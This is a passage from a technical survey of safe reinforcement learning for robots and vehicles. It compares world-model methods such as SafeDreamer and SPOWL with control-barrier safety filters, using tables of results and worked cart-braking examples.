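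In a separate car-racing test, where the cost was the number of steps with a skidding wheel, SafeDreamer reduced the average cost from DreamerV3's 580 to 0.04, and the reward fell only from 775 to 763. On a racetrack with barriers, the cost fell from 56 to 0.43 and the reward from 32 to 25. In simulated traffic, the car arrived in all 10 test drives but still violated the constraint, spending an average of 2.2 steps in a collision or off the road.

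### Later results with adaptive limits

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) found in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that a fixed limit on a plan's predicted long-term costs works poorly while the agent learns. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so these predicted costs are high. A low limit then rejects almost every plan, so the agent hardly explores, while a high limit permits many violations.

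SPOWL compares each plan with the current safe policy. A plan qualifies if its predicted reward is at least the policy's average and its predicted cost is no higher than the policy's average. The agent executes the plan's first action only if the critics also score it at least as well as the policy's action on both reward and cost. The cost limit adapts as the policy learns, but it is relative to the policy's own predicted cost, so a plan with a predicted cost of 10 meets the limit if the policy's average is also 10.

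The comparison used measured positions and distances instead of images. The table gives reward and cost per episode after five million steps. TD-MPC2 is the base method without safety:

| Task | SPOWL: reward / cost | SafeDreamer: reward / cost | TD-MPC2: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal 1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| Point robot, goal 2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
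| Point robot, push | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| Car, goal 1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| Dog-like robot, goal 1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
| Ant-like robot, goal 1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 61.0 / 70.9 |

SPOWL earned more reward than SafeDreamer on every task. SafeDreamer had the lower cost on five tasks, but on three of those it earned almost no reward, and a robot that stays still incurs no cost. On the ant task, SafeDreamer could not start collecting data because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps. SPOWL does not yet accept images, so the results don't show which method is better with cameras.

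Low final costs also don't show how much cost accumulated during training. On the first task, SPOWL's cost averaged 0.0133 per step over the whole of training, or about 66,500 in total over five million steps. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge the early violations and leave reducing them to future work.

*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues) comes closer to a switching filter. Its agent has one actor for reward and another for safety. At each step, the agent predicts the total safety cost of continuing with the reward actor and switches to the safety actor if that total exceeds a budget. Using images as input, it achieved nearly zero safety cost in tasks where a robot circles inside a boundary. But the safety actor is also trained with a Lagrange multiplier, and there is no guarantee that it can avoid the predicted failure.

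### An expected cost is not an envelope

Suppose each step against the wall adds a cost of 1. One cart touches the wall for two steps in every run. Another avoids it in 99 of 100 runs and spends 200 steps against it in the other. Both have an expected cost of 2 and meet SafeDreamer's limit, but neither stays in a safe set.

A limit on expected cost constrains one policy's average over its usual starting states and chance events. Unlike an envelope, it does not identify the states from which the cart can still stop, so it gives no assurance if someone pushes the cart to an unusual position. Discounting weakens the limit further. With a factor of 0.997 per step, a collision at step 1,000 counts about 5% as much as an immediate one. If the true undiscounted expected cost were exactly zero, failures would have probability zero for that policy and those starting states only, but the learned estimates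 cannot establish that the true cost is zero.

In return, the method needs only a cost signal, not a known safe set or backup policy. The cost networks train along with the encoder, so they adapt to its changes, but their accuracy at any given moment is unknown. The cost limit also applies to whole runs. If a failure ends the run and incurs a cost of 1, the undiscounted expected cost is the probability that a run fails, which a one-step guarantee may bound only loosely. A designer can estimate this probability by testing the finished policy. If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure probability is about 1%, compared with 26% after only 10 runs without a failure.

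### Collecting data before any action can be certified

SafeDreamer and the latent filters learn from failures, but on a real machine even the first failure may be unacceptable. A filter with too little data, however, may be unable to certify any action. Capone and colleagues address this case for control-affine machines with a known barrier function and unknown dynamics.

The algorithm learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. For every action, it predicts dB/dt and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. If any actions meet the barrier condition with this pessimistic value, the filter chooses the one closest to the nominal action. If none do, the algorithm adds the allowance instead and tries the action with the highest optimistic value.

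Take the cart at 5 m and 4 m/s with λ = 1, so dB/dt must be at least −1. Suppose the model gives these estimates:

| Action | Predicted dB/dt | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | −4 ± 0.5 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Brake fully | −0.5 ± 3 | −3.5 | 2.5 |

Neither action passes, so the algorithm brakes fully. If the measurement changes the estimate to 0 ± 0.4, the pessimistic value is −0.4 and full braking passes. If the brakes had been useless, the measurement would have shown that, and the algorithm would have tried something else.

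The algorithm has to learn enough before B reaches zero. For speeds up to 4 m/s and accelerations up to 2 m/s², B can fall by at most about 10 per second, so a cart that starts at B = 1 has at least 0.1 s to learn. If the algorithm needs up to 100 measurements, it must take one every millisecond.

The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, some action passes the test again before the state reaches the boundary, and the machine stays safe. This probability covers the whole run. The proof assumes:

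- The machine starts strictly inside a closed and bounded safe set.
- Some action always meets the barrier condition with a fixed positive margin.
- The designer knows limits on how fast the state and B can change.
- The measurement noise is Gaussian, and the unknown dynamics belong to a class of smooth functions with a known complexity bound.

Knowing a valid B is a strong requirement when the dynamics are unknown, because B depends on what the brakes can do. The theorem's formula also appears to give too small a number of measurements. The proof raises that number to a power, the sixth for two state variables and one input, but the printed condition omits the power.

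The evidence comes from simulations that started with 10 data points and allowed up to 100,000 measurements per second. The filter could certify actions again after about 6 s in a cruise-control example and after 2 s in a quadrotor example, and B stayed positive in both. At low sampling rates the method sometimes failed, though less often than random exploration.

A camera-based filter running at 15 images per second takes measurements thousands of times less often. A neural world model also lacks the Gaussian process's proven error bound, and the slippery-zone test showed that disagreement among networks cannot replace it. For a machine with a stable inner loop, the safe learning reference governor is a gentler way to start because its first commands are small.

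### Training with the filter on

Using the safety filter during training prevents accidents while the agent explores and lets the policy learn to act with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that this need not lower the best performance a safe policy can reach. The paper also notes that a policy trained without a filter may keep proposing unsafe actions when one is added later. The filter's corrections can also push the system into situations the policy has not learned to handle, as sometimes happened with the arm in LatentCBF.

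The policy may come to depend on the filter. At 5 m and 4 m/s, the filter with α = 0.9 requires braking at 1.49 m/s². Whether the actor proposes to accelerate, coast or brake gently, the cart brakes at 1.49 m/s² and earns the same reward. The critic therefore doesn't learn to rate braking higher, and the actor may never learn to brake. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns of this dependence but describes it as harmless if the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

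*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) blends the proposed action with a safe one, giving the safe action more weight as the risk rises. The executed action still depends on the proposal, so the actor keeps receiving a learning signal. Blending alone does not ensure safety. For example, an equal mix of accelerating and braking at 2 m/s² makes the cart coast, and the safe action needs a weight of about 87% to reach the required braking of 1.49 m/s².

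Other researchers want to remove the filter after training, often to save computation. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) filters actions in simulation and adds a reward term that favours actions that meet the barrier condition. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. The paper's theorem shows that a continuous-time filter remains nearly safe in a simulation with short time steps. The theorem applies to a simplified model with the filter on, so it doesn't cover the unfiltered policy that runs on the robot.

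In a later test, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots with a filter and then removed it. With soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. With CBF-RL, a single robot collided in at most 4% of episodes, but three robots that had inertia and faced four obstacles collided in 44% of episodes when they sensed only their surroundings and 67% when they observed the whole scene.

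The proposed method learns only from the actions the robots executed. It also computes the filter's corrections for artificial near-collision states, which filtered training rarely reaches, and trains the policy to imitate those corrections. The policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes with local sensing, but when given the whole scene as input, they collided in 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles.

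Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound for robots whose action is their velocity. If the unfiltered policy lets B fall at most ν per second faster than the barrier condition allows, B never drops below −ν/λ. This bound has the same form as the margin for model error. The training loss gives a bound on collisions only if the artificial states cover those the robots meet in use, so a new policy or environment requires checking this coverage again.

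For a Dreamer agent, the designer also has to decide whether to apply the filter during imagined rollouts. If the filter acts only on the real machine, the actor trains on unfiltered imagined actions, and the world model has little data on their consequences. If the filter also acts in imagination, the actor learns to work with it, but every imagined step needs a filter calculation, and this training must pause after each encoder update until there is a new filter.
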